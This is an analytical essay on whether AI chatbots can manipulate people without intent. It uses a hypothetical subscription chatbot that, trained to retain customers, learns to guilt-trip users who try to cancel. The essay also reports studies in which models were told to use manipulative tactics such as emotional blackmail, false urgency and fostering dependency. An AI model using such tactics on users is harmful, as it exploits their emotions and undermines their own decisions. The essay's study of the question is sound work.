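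In a third, less successful test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach him, since it stopped once he already had the knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, it may have recognised their purpose from the start, and the added sentence led it to prioritise avoiding harm over being helpful.

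*Compared to What?* (2026) argues that researchers can't change a fact in a prompt without also changing the wording, and a model may react to the wording. This makes it hard to test intent by editing prompts. Suppose a chatbot pleads with customers to stay, but stops when one mentions that her contract runs until December. It may be responding to the legal tone and not to the guarantee that she will stay. Investigators could check this by having other customers mention a contract that ended last December. If the pleas stop only when the contract is still running, the guarantee is a more plausible explanation. Investigators would need many conversations of each kind, because a chatbot that picks its words partly at random will sometimes change its reply even when the prompt stays the same.

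*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, tested 13 models in longer conversations. Each model played an assistant in 1,000 invented situations, such as a user choosing a pension or asking for emotional support. GPT-4o played the user. In each of four turns, the assistant wrote a private thought and a message that the user saw. GPT-4o also acted as the judge, reading both the thoughts and the messages and scoring each conversation from 0 to 10 for each of 15 manipulative strategies. Four models, including Gemini-3.1-pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150.

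The judge used the thoughts to help identify strategic aims that the visible messages might conceal. But the main results combine thoughts and messages in a single score, so they don't show how often the two diverged, or how many messages would have looked innocent without the thoughts. Each assistant also received an instruction, hidden from the user, that set its main objective. The scores may therefore partly measure obedience, with the aim coming from the instruction, as it did in the banana game.

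Yue and colleagues also changed the instructions. When they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to pursue ends such as prolonging the conversation or making the user more dependent, its score for encouraging dependency rose by 0.70 and its score for emotional blackmail by 0.36. When they told it to respect the user's autonomy, these scores fell by 1.41 and 1.03. GPT-5.4's effect on the simulated user hardly changed. DeepSeek's tactics therefore depended on the goal it received, which is some evidence of functional intent. But its score for fabrication fell under both kinds of instruction, so it didn't use more of every tactic when given a harmful goal. A more direct test would keep the harmful instruction and have the user announce early that he will do what the assistant wants. If the emotional pressure then stopped, it would look much more like a way of getting him to comply.

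### Written reasoning and internal activity

If a chatbot writes "she feels bad about leaving, so I'll mention how hurt I am" and then sends the plea, the plea may still have a different cause, because the written thought is also text that the model has learned to produce. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested whether changing the written reasoning changes what a model does next. The researchers stopped a model at 240 points in its reasoning about moves on a grid and added a sentence saying that its second-choice move was correct. This swayed the model less when it was already confident of its first choice, with a correlation of −0.42 between confidence and susceptibility. The correlation shrank to −0.18 after controlling for how far the reasoning had gone.

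So some of what a model writes late in its reasoning may have little influence on a choice it has nearly made. Written reasoning may still be useful evidence despite this result, because a confident person also ignores a single contrary remark. A comparable experiment for the cancellation chatbot would be to delete the sentence about guilt from its reasoning and see whether it still sends the plea.

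Ashton sees a great advantage in being able to inspect an algorithm, since no court can look inside a defendant's mind. Inspecting a language model means interpreting the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers can find a pattern in these numbers that seems to correspond to some property, strengthen it, and observe what the model does. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports an experiment with a pattern that, when strengthened in an empty conversation, made a model more likely to treat statements as factual. After a long conversation about chakras, strengthening the same pattern had the opposite effect. A pattern that seemed to represent "making her feel guilty" in short tests might likewise represent something else an hour into an emotional conversation.

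Internal activity is useful for testing functional intent if it helps predict what a model would do in changed circumstances. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) cites a finding from the same year that tools for reading this activity did not improve on predictions made from the model's written reasoning. But the paper also used such tools to identify which internal representations carried the influence of a change the researchers had made, and it suggests combining the tools with the written reasoning. Neither source of evidence is yet reliable enough to replace changing the circumstances and observing what the model does.

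### Whether language models can intend anything

A sceptic could accept every result of these tests and still deny that the chatbot has intentions. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a language model only maps inputs to probable outputs. On this view, the model's words have meaning because people give them meaning, the model isn't committed to its outputs, and reasons don't guide them. Picking the next piece of text partly at random adds variety but doesn't make the result a choice. Keshet rejects the reply that functional organisation is enough for agency.

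*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, finding no strong evidence that these models have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. Philosophers use "intentionality" for the way words or thoughts are about something, which is different from intending to act. The paper discusses the philosopher Grindrod's argument that a model's words can be about things because the model uses a mapping between its internal states and the world. Even if Grindrod is right, the paper argues, it doesn't follow that the model uses the mapping intentionally. This is correct, and it applies to the chatbot. "You will hurt me" could be a meaningful sentence about the future whether or not the chatbot intends to do anything with it.

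On the other side, *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that intending requires less than people suppose. It uses a legal definition from Duff that doesn't mention planning. Under this definition, someone acts with the intention of causing a result if he wants the result, believes his action might cause it, and acts because of that belief. The paper suggests that a system rewarded for a result could count as wanting it, and that training partly substitutes for belief if it makes an action more frequent because the action tends to bring about the result. The paper admits that this may be too loose a use of "belief", since some of these systems learn which actions are rewarded without being able to predict what the actions will do.

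Ward and colleagues use a fuller notion of belief. They think it is reasonable to attribute intent to GPT-4 because it adapts to changed circumstances across many tasks, and they cite a mathematical proof that a system that adapts well enough must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Ashton points out that people already recognise purposes in crows that bend wire into hooks, octopuses that use tools, and swarms of bees that choose a nest site. These examples show that intentions don't require a human brain, though a sceptic can reply that these animals are all alive and have needs.

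Keshet accurately describes language models as probabilistic mappings, but that doesn't rule out intent. A complete description of a choirmaster's neurons wouldn't mention guilt or altos, yet he could still be trying to make an alto feel too guilty to leave. Keshet is also mainly concerned with moral responsibility, which requires more than intent. A three-year-old who cries to get a biscuit has an intention but isn't morally responsible. So Keshet could be right that language models aren't responsible for anything they do, and some of them might still act with intent.

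A more serious objection concerns commitment, which philosophers and computer scientists have often treated as part of intending. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) summarises the philosopher Michael Bratman's idea that someone who intends to do something looks for a way to do it, rules out conflicting plans, and keeps track of whether she is succeeding. A chatbot that sends one plea and then forgets the conversation shows little of this. But if the first plea fails and the chatbot tries a discount, then a reminder of old times, while never mentioning the cancellation link, it behaves much more like someone committed to keeping the subscriber. Experiments can reveal this kind of commitment, though not the owned commitment Keshet has in mind.

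*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions the behavioural approach itself. It criticises a definition on which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it pursues that goal. The standard illustration is a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. The paper objects that even with agreed definitions of cheese and of intention, we would still have to decide what counts as *wanting* cheese. The same difficulty arises with the chatbot, because we could predict most of its pleas by supposing that it wants subscribers to stay, that it wants conversations to last, or that it is playing the part of a jilted friend. Changing the circumstances can rule out some of these descriptions, but no finite number of tests will rule out all but one. For example, a chatbot that still pleads after the subscriber has agreed to stay is probably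 not pleading to keep her.

### Functional intent and the human requirements

Functional intent is enough to meet some of the requirements that philosophers place on human manipulators. The evidence for Joan's unconscious motive was how her present-giving would change if her relatives called more often or felt no guilt. If a chatbot passes the equivalent tests, there is as much reason to attribute a motive to it as to her. Anyone who thinks that only conscious beings can have motives needs an argument that doesn't rely on these tests.

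Functional intent also supplies the aim in Marcia Baron's combination of aim and recklessness, but showing recklessness takes further evidence. Investigators could first check whether the chatbot can tell warranted from unwarranted guilt when asked. They could then have one customer cancel because she has lost her job and another because she is bored. If the chatbot recognises that the first customer has nothing to feel guilty about, but pleads with her as often as with the second, its behaviour shows the indifference we call reckless in a person. The chatbot may not consciously accept a risk, as criminal law requires, but Baron doesn't require manipulators to be aware even of their intentions.

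The cancellation chatbot probably doesn't meet the stricter requirement of intending the subscriber to make a mistake, though a system rewarded for persuading people of false beliefs might well come to meet it. To test whether a system chooses a reply because it is manipulative, investigators would check whether the system stops choosing that reply when it would no longer be manipulative.

Nobody has run any of these tests on the cancellation chatbot, so the facts of the case don't settle whether it has functional intent. The answer would be the same for the subscriber in the second month and the one in the fourth, unless the firm retrained the chatbot in between. Two chatbots that send the same plea could differ in intent, if one sends it to keep subscribers and the other only repeats a learned pattern. A subscriber couldn't tell from the plea which chatbot had written it.

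## Accounts that ask why the behaviour occurs

To test for functional intent, investigators change a chatbot's circumstances and see what it does. Some philosophers instead look at how the chatbot came to send the plea. Things can exist because of their effects even when nobody intended those effects. For example, some orchids have flowers that look and smell like female bees, and the males that try to mate with them spread the pollen. Nobody planned this resemblance. It evolved because orchids that fooled more bees left more offspring.

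The hurt reply became common in the cancellation chatbot's conversations in much the same way. An account that doesn't require intent can use this kind of explanation, rather than the usual appeal to intention, to distinguish manipulation from influence that just happens.

### Behaviour that occurs because it works

Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson proposed such an account in a 2022 chapter, which *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* summarises. For a behaviour to count as manipulation, it must meet two conditions:

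1. It tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making.
2. This tendency is part of the reason why the behaviour occurs.

Condition 2 supplements intent-free definitions such as Anne Barnhill's and Allen Wood's, which would otherwise cover too much. If Jane mistakes a streak of mud for a crack, the mud has given her a false belief but hasn't manipulated her. Pepp and her co-authors also describe Daniel, who has been sober for three months and has left a relationship built on drinking together. He sees a stranger who looks very like his former partner and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger's appearance has changed what Daniel wants without engaging his judgement. Condition 2 excludes both cases, since people's tendency to mistake mud for cracks doesn't explain why the mud is there, and the effect on people like Daniel doesn't explain why the stranger looks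 that way.

The algorithm that learned to show extremist videos, by contrast, meets both conditions. In the full example, it also pairs the videos with gun advertisements, because it measures interest in advertisements by clicks. It shows the videos partly because they keep people watching longer than they would rationally have chosen. Pepp and her co-authors therefore conclude that it manipulates its users.

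How large a part the tendency plays can sometimes be calculated. In the earlier example, training with β set to 100 raised the hurt reply's share of cancelling conversations from 1 per cent to about 80. If guilt accounts for 50 of the 60 extra subscribers per thousand, then without it the hurt reply would have scored only 0.01 more than the plain one, and training would have changed its odds to

(1/99) × e^(0.01 × 100),

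which puts it in about 2.7 per cent of conversations. So guilt explains why the reply is common, though not why the chatbot was able to produce it at all. The firm could check this by comparing the chatbot before and after the reward stage, or by training another copy with a score that ignores retention. A subscriber who has only the messages could do neither.

On this account, the chatbot manipulated both the subscriber in the second month and the one in the fourth, because the reply had the same history in both cases. It did not manipulate the subscribers who received the plain reply, although the same training objective applied to them. The account can also give a different result from tests of functional intent. A chatbot that keeps pleading after a customer has explained that her contract runs until December may be acting only from habit, but the account still counts this as manipulation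 because the chatbot acquired the habit through pleas that kept customers from leaving.

### A present concept, loose talk or a better concept

Pepp and her co-authors consider three ways to interpret their proposal. It could describe the concept of manipulation that people already have, with a small adjustment to existing definitions. It could mean that machines don't literally manipulate anyone, but that talking as if they do helps people understand their interactions with machines. Or it could recommend changing the concept so that it deals better with machines. They tentatively prefer the third interpretation.

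The reasons for adopting these accounts are practical. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* argues that seemingly manipulative algorithms threaten people's autonomy and well-being, and that we want to know who is responsible and how to prevent some of the harm. If an algorithm can itself manipulate, people can object to it without first finding an engineer with bad intentions. Companies are then responsible for taking precautions before they release such systems.

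The proposal is harder to defend as a description of the present concept. People do say that algorithms manipulate them, but many philosophers who have studied the concept think it includes an intention, and ordinary usage is too inconsistent to settle the matter. Treating such talk as loose avoids this dispute. That works well enough when somebody says that a video site "wants" her to stay up late, since it doesn't matter whether the site really does. But a customer who complains that a chatbot manipulated her needs to be able to say that she means it literally, and this approach lets the firm reply that she was speaking loosely.

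Changing a concept is sometimes sensible. Biologists stopped counting whales as fish because a concept based on ancestry and anatomy explained more than one based on living in the sea. But a recommendation to change a concept can't refute a claim about what it means now. If someone argues that a chatbot didn't manipulate anyone because manipulation requires intent, replying that the word would be more useful without that requirement doesn't show that they are wrong. Two people could agree about everything the chatbot did and about what "manipulation" now means, and still disagree about what it should mean.

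A revised concept may also keep connotations that no longer fit. Calling someone a manipulator is usually an accusation, but an algorithm can't be guilty of anything if it isn't a moral agent. The revision is easiest to defend if people who adopt it treat "this system manipulates" as a reason to fix the system, and argue separately about who is to blame.

### Influence that is indifferent to reasons

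In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influence that is aimed at a particular goal and whose means are not explained by the purpose of revealing reasons to the target. This definition doesn't require an intention to mislead. Revealing a reason means, roughly, helping someone see and respond to a consideration that bears on what they should do, think or feel. An argument can do this, but so can a picture or a display of emotion.

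Klenk illustrates the definition with a website that makes subscriptions hard to cancel. Cancelling takes so many steps because the design's function is to keep subscribers, and none of the steps is there to show them why they might want to stay. Similarly, a system that recommends the next video selects whatever will keep the viewer watching, regardless of whether she has any reason to watch it. Klenk used to call this indifference carelessness, but dropped the term because it suggested laziness, and manipulators often take great care over their methods.

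The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that this view requires the manipulator to have a certain mindset. If so, it can't be applied to a chatbot until someone settles whether it has a mind. Klenk, however, offers the view as a way to identify manipulation without intention.

Klenk's work supports both readings. According to his *(Online) Manipulation* (2021), a manipulator aims for someone to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether the method reveals any reasons there may be for it. The encyclopedia's summary follows this definition closely. The article also describes manipulators as lacking an intention to reveal reasons, and says that whether people manipulate depends on their intentions. It allows that a manipulator's thoughts may be unconscious, but the definition still requires an aim. In the Cardiff University blog post *Types of Social Influence and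 Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), however, Klenk says that influence can be non-accidental without being intentional, and that what a recommender system optimises for can explain its influence. *Rethinking Manipulation*, published two weeks later, explicitly looks at functions instead of intentions. The encyclopedia is therefore right about the 2021 definition, but the 2024 posts support reading Klenk's view as not requiring a mindset.

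The functional reading also avoids a problem with the earlier one. In 2021 Klenk doubted that machines could aim to reveal reasons, since most couldn't grasp causes, let alone reasons. If they can't, then on the earlier reading every influence that a machine exerts for some goal is manipulation, including an accurate flood warning. In a note to *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, he writes that he is no longer sure whether this inability would make technology inherently manipulative or mean that the word doesn't apply to it. The functional reading requires neither conclusion, because revealing reasons can be part of a system's function whether or not the system can aim at anything. It is part of a flood-warning system's function, for example, if developers reward the system only for messages that help people understand the danger.

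But if a mindless thing can be indifferent, the mud is as indifferent to Jane's reasons as the recommender is to its viewers'. Only the requirement of a goal or function keeps the mud from counting as manipulative. On the functional reading, then, Klenk's view depends on explaining behaviour by its effects, as does the view of Pepp and her co-authors. The remaining difference is that Pepp and her co-authors also require influence that bypasses reason, while Klenk adds only the requirement that the choice of means not be explained by their revealing reasons.

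### When an injustice explains the behaviour

*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* sets out a separate account of Klenk's, on which behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. This definition doesn't mention a manipulator. Klenk applies it to Othello. If a bad dream had led Othello to believe that Desdemona was unfaithful, his mistake would be tragic, but he wouldn't have been manipulated. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, his belief would be true, but he could still complain about how Iago brought him to it. Replacing Iago with an android wouldn't change what is wrong with Othello's state of mind, so there is no need to decide what the android intends.

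The words "in the right way" exclude some distant causes. Klenk borrows a case from the philosopher David Enoch in which a kidnapper keeps a woman in a cellar with almost nothing but a piano, and she grows to love playing it. She wouldn't have started playing without the kidnapping. But her passion could have developed in similar circumstances without any injustice, so Klenk doesn't count it as manipulated. He acknowledges that a full defence would need a theory of which explanations are relevant.

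Klenk supports the account with an unpublished experiment that he carried out with Xun Liu and Jeff Hancock. Participants agreed that a set of short stories described manipulation but disagreed about whether the victims had been deceived, harmed, played or unconsciously influenced. Klenk suggests that the participants were all responding to an injustice, which each story plausibly contained. This is possible, but we would also expect these results if, as Shlomo Cohen thinks, manipulation has several typical features and no essential one.

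More seriously, the account covers too much. An injustice explains why a cashier hands money to a robber, but the robber coerces the cashier rather than manipulating him. Klenk himself applies the account to a well-known story about underpasses built so low that they kept some groups of people from reaching a public beach, and concludes that the city's architecture manipulated them. It seems more accurate to say that the architecture obstructed them.

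To apply the account to the hurt reply, we have to say what the injustice is. Klenk supposes at one point that people are entitled to the truth. If they are, and the chatbot can't be hurt, then the subscriber is wronged by being told that it can, and that wrong explains why she stayed. She could then have been manipulated although nothing manipulated her. Klenk accepts that this may leave nobody to blame for what has already happened, and prefers to ask who is responsible for preventing it in future. Whether she was manipulated depends on what subscribers are entitled to, a question about justice that can't be answered by examining the chatbot's training.

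### A plea copied from novels and sales scripts

The three accounts disagree most clearly about two variants of the cancellation chatbot. In one, the developers never train the chatbot on retention, and it copies the hurt reply from novels and sales scripts. In the other, they train it on retention, but the training favours honest advice.

| Case | Explained by its tendency to bypass reason | Indifference, read functionally | Injustice |
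|---|---|---|---|
| Hurt reply learned from the retention score | Manipulative | Manipulative | She is manipulated if the reply wrongs her |
| Hurt reply copied from novels and scripts | Only if its success elsewhere counts | Only if the reply has the function of influencing her | She is manipulated if the reply wrongs her |
| Honest advice learned from the retention score | Not manipulative | Manipulative | She is not manipulated |
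| Stranger who resembles Daniel's former partner | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Daniel is not manipulated |

The copying chatbot sends the hurt reply in 1 of every 100 conversations about cancelling, and the reply works as well as it does in the original case. But its effect on these subscribers doesn't explain why the chatbot sends it, because the chatbot would have sent it just as often if they had all ignored it.

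But pleas are in the sales scripts partly because they work, since sales managers keep the lines that retain customers and drop the ones that don't. Suppose that leaving all the sales scripts out of the training text would reduce the frequency of the hurt reply from 1 in 100 conversations to 1 in 400. The success of such pleas with other customers would then help explain three-quarters of the chatbot's hurt replies. It is less clear whether pleas appear in the novels because they work. A novelist may include a plea because real people plead, and people may plead because it works, but a novelist can also write a plea that fails.

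Taken literally, condition 2 may therefore be met, since it doesn't limit how long the explanation can be. This seems too broad, because a parrot that learned "don't leave me" from a salesman would then be manipulating his guests. Many everyday phrases caught on because they move people, and anyone who repeated one without thinking could also count as a manipulator. The piano case suggests that a distant cause can be real but still be the wrong kind of explanation.

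On a stricter and more plausible reading, whatever keeps the behaviour going has to be sensitive to the behaviour's effect on the people it now influences. The parrot would meet this condition if guests who stayed longer fed it nuts and it learned to say the phrase more often. The copying chatbot doesn't meet it, at least at first. Klenk's indifference view, read functionally, gives a similar answer, because the copied reply doesn't have the function of getting anyone to stay, even if the firm hopes that the chatbot as a whole will.

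This can change without further training. If the chatbot sends the hurt reply in 1 conversation in 100, the number of subscribers who stay rises from 100 to 100.6 per thousand, which the firm is unlikely to notice. If it happened to send the reply in half of these conversations, 130 per thousand would stay, and a firm that compared this chatbot with another would probably choose it for that reason. The reply's effect would then explain why subscribers receive it, which seems enough for condition 2, though it would not explain why the chatbot can write it.

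Even on the stricter reading, two identical chatbots could differ in whether they manipulate. By a fluke, imitation alone could produce a chatbot with exactly the same numerical settings as one trained on retention. The two would respond identically to every customer in every circumstance, so no test of functional intent could tell them apart, but only the one trained on retention would manipulate anyone. Pepp and her co-authors could reply that this is no stranger than the difference between a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery, which also lies in how they were made. That reply is fair when the purpose is to trace responsibility, but it is less convincing to a subscriber, who loses as much either way and has a much stronger complaint than Jane has against the mud.

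### Honest advice selected because it works

Now suppose the developers train the chatbot on retention and it learns to remind the subscriber, truthfully, that her unused credits will expire if she leaves. The reminder keeps 180 of every 1,000 people, more than the hurt reply does. The chatbot sends the reminder only because it works, just as it did with the hurt reply.

The reminder isn't manipulation on Pepp and her co-authors' account, because it gives the subscriber something relevant to weigh and so fails condition 1. It seems to be manipulation on Klenk's view. Klenk adapts a case from Moti Gorin in which a politician gives voters good arguments only because she expects arguments to win the election. He thinks she is manipulating them, because she cares only whether her tactics succeed.

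His own test may not support this verdict. *Interpersonal Manipulation* says that someone who isn't manipulating would have chosen a different method if the first hadn't revealed reasons. The politician passes this test when her voters respond only to reasons, because arguments that revealed none would lose her the election and she would try something else. To detect her indifference, we have to compare methods that work equally well. If she would be just as willing to use empty slogans that won as many votes, revealing reasons matters to her only as a means of winning. The reminder gets the same result, because a meaningless jingle that also kept 180 subscribers would earn the same score.

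By this test, much honest commerce is manipulation. *Interpersonal Manipulation* says that a marketer can put up a poster about a medicine's real benefits without manipulating its readers, even if he doesn't care about the aims of every one of them. But if he chose an informative poster only because informative posters sell, he is in the same position as the politician. In the 2021 article, Klenk accepts that very many economic interactions may count as manipulative, and replies that manipulation isn't always bad. This reply is consistent, but it makes the word "manipulation" less useful for judging chatbots. The reminder and the plea would both be manipulative, and we would need another word for what is wrong with the plea.

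In Kant's example, a prudent shopkeeper charges everyone a fair price because it is good for business. Kant denied that this had moral worth, but he didn't think the customers had been cheated. Likewise, the chatbot deserves no credit for its honesty, but the subscriber has still received honest advice.

Klenk is right that the source of the advice matters, though mainly because of what may happen later. If the firm changes its terms so that credits no longer expire, continued training on retention would not discourage the chatbot from saying that they do. The developers could guard against this by discarding any reply that gives the subscriber nothing true and relevant to consider, then training the chatbot for retention on the remaining replies. If the hurt reply would keep 160 subscribers and the best remaining honest reply would keep 130, the chatbot would still send the honest one because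 it reveals reasons, which would meet Klenk's requirement.

### Whether explanation brings intent back

A critic might say that these accounts have only renamed intention, since doing something on purpose mostly means doing it because of the effect it will have. If the hurt reply occurs because it makes people feel guilty and stay, the critic may see no difference between that and trying to make them feel guilty.

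The orchid's flowers resemble bees because of the effect on bees, but the orchid isn't trying to do anything, and it would go on producing the same flowers if every bee in the area died. An effect can explain a behaviour through intention, when a person foresees the effect and acts for the sake of it, or through selection, which needs no foresight. The explanatory condition covers both. It also covers Manne's Joan, whose presents get bigger when her relatives neglect her, whether or not she has an unconscious intention.

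Whether the hurt reply meets condition 2 depends on which of its features, such as the appeal to guilt or its greater length, gave it its advantage. This resembles the earlier difficulty about intention, where whether the travel designer intended a false deadline depended on how she thought of the winning page. But the developers can find out which feature mattered without knowing what anyone was thinking. They can write a reply of the same length without the appeal to guilt and count how many subscribers it keeps.

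The critic could also point out that people chose the score, so the explanation still starts with a human aim. That is true of the original case, but the account doesn't depend on it. Suppose the developers meant to reward the chatbot for satisfied customers, but a mislabelled spreadsheet column made the program reward it for customers who stayed. Nobody would have intended to train it to retain customers, let alone to make them feel guilty, but the plea would still have become common because it kept people from leaving.

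## Judging the influence by its effect on reasoning

A subscriber who receives the hurt reply can't inspect the chatbot's training, but she knows some things about her own decision, such as how she felt when she chose to stay and whether she would choose the same way again. A second group of intent-free accounts relies only on facts of this kind. On these accounts, whether an influence is manipulative depends on what it does to the target's reasoning, regardless of what anyone intended or how the behaviour came about.

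### Definitions that mention only the target

Allen Wood describes manipulation as influence that circumvents or subverts a person's rational choice, and he allows that it can happen without a manipulator. On this view, if phone tariffs became so complicated over the years that customers gave up comparing them, the tariffs could manipulate those customers even if no manager ever wanted to confuse them.

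Anne Barnhill's definition of manipulation is more specific about what goes wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it as "directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions such that she falls short of ideals" for them, in ways that are typically or probably against her self-interest. These ideals resemble the norms in Noggle's 1996 paper, *Manipulative Actions*, which compares parts of the victim's mind to levers that the manipulator adjusts. Barnhill's definition also covers influence that moves beliefs, desires, or emotions away from an ideal, but it doesn't require anyone to intend that result.

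The hurt reply seems to meet this definition when a subscriber can no longer afford the service. She owes the chatbot nothing, so her guilt is misplaced, and staying costs her money she needs. Another subscriber may feel the same guilt but use the service every day, so staying is good for her. Whether the reply manipulates her depends on the word "typically" in the definition. If guilt about cancelling usually leads people to keep paying for things they don't use, the reply manipulates her too.

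Noggle's definition has changed since 1996, when he called manipulation an attempt. His 2025 book, *Manipulation*, holds that all ordinary manipulation induces mistakes, and defines it as influence that operates by introducing them. This is the short form of a theory with four main elements, which *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle, 2026) discusses in turn. The short form doesn't mention intention and leaves open whether it is required, because people can introduce mistakes on purpose or, like a careless typist, without noticing. If the definition is read as not requiring intention, it can be applied directly to a chatbot by asking whether its reply worked by way of a mistake.

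This test is narrower than asking whether the subscriber ended up mistaken, because "operates by" means that the mistake must be what influenced her. Suppose the hurt reply leaves her falsely believing that the chatbot has feelings, but she stays only because she can't find the cancellation link. The test isn't met, because the false belief didn't cause her to stay.

### Two ways to read "bypassing reason"

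Writers often summarise such accounts by saying that manipulation bypasses reason, but the phrase is hard to turn into a definition. Read strictly, it covers only influence that produces behaviour without deliberation, the way people imagine hypnosis or subliminal advertising works. A guilt trip involves deliberation, because the subscriber has to read the plea, think about what her leaving would mean for the chatbot and care about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that none of its ten everyday tactics would count as manipulation on this reading. Plain lies wouldn't either, since people can reason well from a false premise.

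Read loosely, the phrase covers any influence that does something other than supply reasons, which includes much that is harmless. A graphic picture of a smoker's lungs and smart clothes at an interview would both be manipulative. So would much moral persuasion, including the encyclopedia's example of the Golden Rule, which invites people to imagine being on the receiving end of what they are about to do. If a chatbot asked a customer how her sister would feel about losing the family plan without warning, it would be appealing to the customer's feelings, but the question would be fair.

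One could respond that feelings are often part of good reasoning, so only inappropriate ones bypass it. But according to the encyclopedia, we then have to decide which emotional appeals are appropriate, which is nearly the question we started with. The decision is easy enough when the plea comes from software that can't be hurt. It is harder if the reply includes the true statement that the support team will miss its bonus. The team's disappointment would be real, but it is doubtful whether a customer should consider it when deciding what to spend.

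Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna and Massimo Renzo, describe manipulation as making deliberation worse rather than bypassing it. This account explains the guilt trip well, but it requires a standard of good deliberation, and the encyclopedia notes that the standard could rest on several kinds of reasons. A reader cancelling her local newspaper may have strong financial reasons to leave and some civic reason to stay. A reply that makes her feel guilty then makes her respond worse to the financial reasons, but perhaps better to the civic one.

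### Comparing a choice with a better-informed one

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines manipulation without settling which mental processes count as reasoning. On this definition, a statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move the addressee's behaviour further from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. It is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move her beliefs about that question further from what she would endorse under those conditions. A person is in semi-ideal conditions once she has seen all the relevant publicly available information and has had enough time to think, given how difficult the matter is.

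These conditions don't guarantee that she thinks well or believes what she reads. Tarsney keeps them modest so that researchers could put real people in them, or close to them, and see what they choose. "Endorse" here means to approve of something for her actual self in her actual circumstances. For example, a patient with a strange rash should see a doctor before choosing a cream. A fully informed version of her wouldn't need the appointment, but would still endorse it for her actual self.

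One can measure the distance between beliefs in probabilities. Suppose a subscriber thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that her unused credits will expire if she cancels, and under semi-ideal conditions she would put it at 60 per cent. A reply that lowers her estimate to 20 per cent is deceptive. So is one that raises it to 95 per cent, because she is now 35 points away instead of 30. A reply that raises it to 80 per cent isn't deceptive, although it leaves her too confident. None of this depends on whether the reply is literally true. In Tarsney's example, a car maker truthfully mentions its safety award but keeps quiet about a rival's award from a more credible organisation.

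People tolerate that sort of thing from car makers, and Tarsney doesn't claim that his definitions match ordinary usage. He offers them as a stricter standard for AI, which can tailor messages to millions of people at once and may become highly trusted. He thinks intention would be a poor basis for this standard because it is controversial whether AI systems have intentions, and a system that can talk voters into supporting an authoritarian is dangerous whether or not it has them.

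Tarsney's standard is what the addressee would endorse rather than what is good for her, because he wants to rule out paternalism. If only her good mattered, a chatbot could exaggerate the benefits of exercise to get her to exercise without manipulating her. But his test still allows some of this. If, on reflection, she would endorse exercising, the exaggeration moves her towards that choice, so it is deceptive about the benefits but not manipulative about the choice. By the same reasoning, the hurt reply doesn't manipulate a subscriber who would have endorsed staying anyway, though she might still object to being made to feel guilty. Renzo, who thinks that well-meaning manipulators also impose their ends on people, would see merit in that objection.

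Tarsney replies to accounts that treat manipulation as bypassing deliberation by arguing that people often do well to skip it, for instance when they take the word of a reliable adviser. That is a good reason not to condemn every shortcut, but it doesn't show that how a person reaches a choice never matters.

Honest advice can also count as manipulative under Tarsney's test. The truthful reminder that unused credits will expire keeps 180 subscribers in 1,000, which is 80 more than the plain reply keeps. Some of those 80 may stay because they hate waste, though with a little more thought they would write off the credits and save a year's fees. If most of the 80 stay for this reason, the reminder is manipulative by the test. If more than 60 do, it also leads more people to a worse decision than the hurt reply could, assuming that the hurt reply changed only 60 decisions. Someone who cares about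 customers' money may welcome that result, but it would make the firm responsible for inferences that its customers drew from a true and relevant fact.

### What the DeepMind experiments measured

Akbulut and colleagues, who published nine experiments on harmful manipulation in March 2026, look for evidence of what they call process harm and outcome harm. Process harm occurs when an influence undermines someone's reasoning, whether or not it succeeds. Outcome harm occurs when an influence changes a person's belief or action to their detriment.

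The 10,101 participants came from Britain (3,590), the United States (3,749) and India (2,762). Each considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, and gave an initial view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third of them then turned over cards with information that favoured one side. The rest talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. In both chat groups, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal of moving the participant in a particular direction. They told it to use manipulative tactics with only one of these groups, and with the other they told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. Afterwards participants gave their final view and had chances to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

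To measure process harm, the researchers used another language model to search Gemini's replies for eight cues, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. They did this only for the policy conversations, where they had checked the model's ratings against human ones. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when Gemini was told to use them and in 8.8 per cent when it wasn't.

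This difference had no significant effect on any of the four policy measures, though both chat groups changed their beliefs and signed petitions more often than the card group. However, the instructed model was better at strengthening beliefs about investments and at reversing people's preferences between supplements. Without the instructions, the model strengthened existing preferences about supplements less often than the cards did.

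Individual cues gave surprising results too. Participants whose conversations contained appeals to guilt or fear were less likely to move in the model's direction, while those whose conversations disparaged another group were more likely to. These results don't establish that guilt backfires, because the researchers didn't assign the cues at random, and Gemini may have used guilt mainly with people who were already resisting.

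A more basic limitation of the outcome measure is that it records whether people changed but not how, which is why the researchers call it "persuasive efficacy". A participant who moved her money after learning something useful about risk counts the same as one who moved it because the model frightened her. The cards don't solve this problem, because they were also one-sided. Neither the outcome measure nor the count of cues in the text shows whether anyone's reasoning got worse. To find that out with Tarsney's method, the researchers would need to know what the same people would endorse with full information and time to think.

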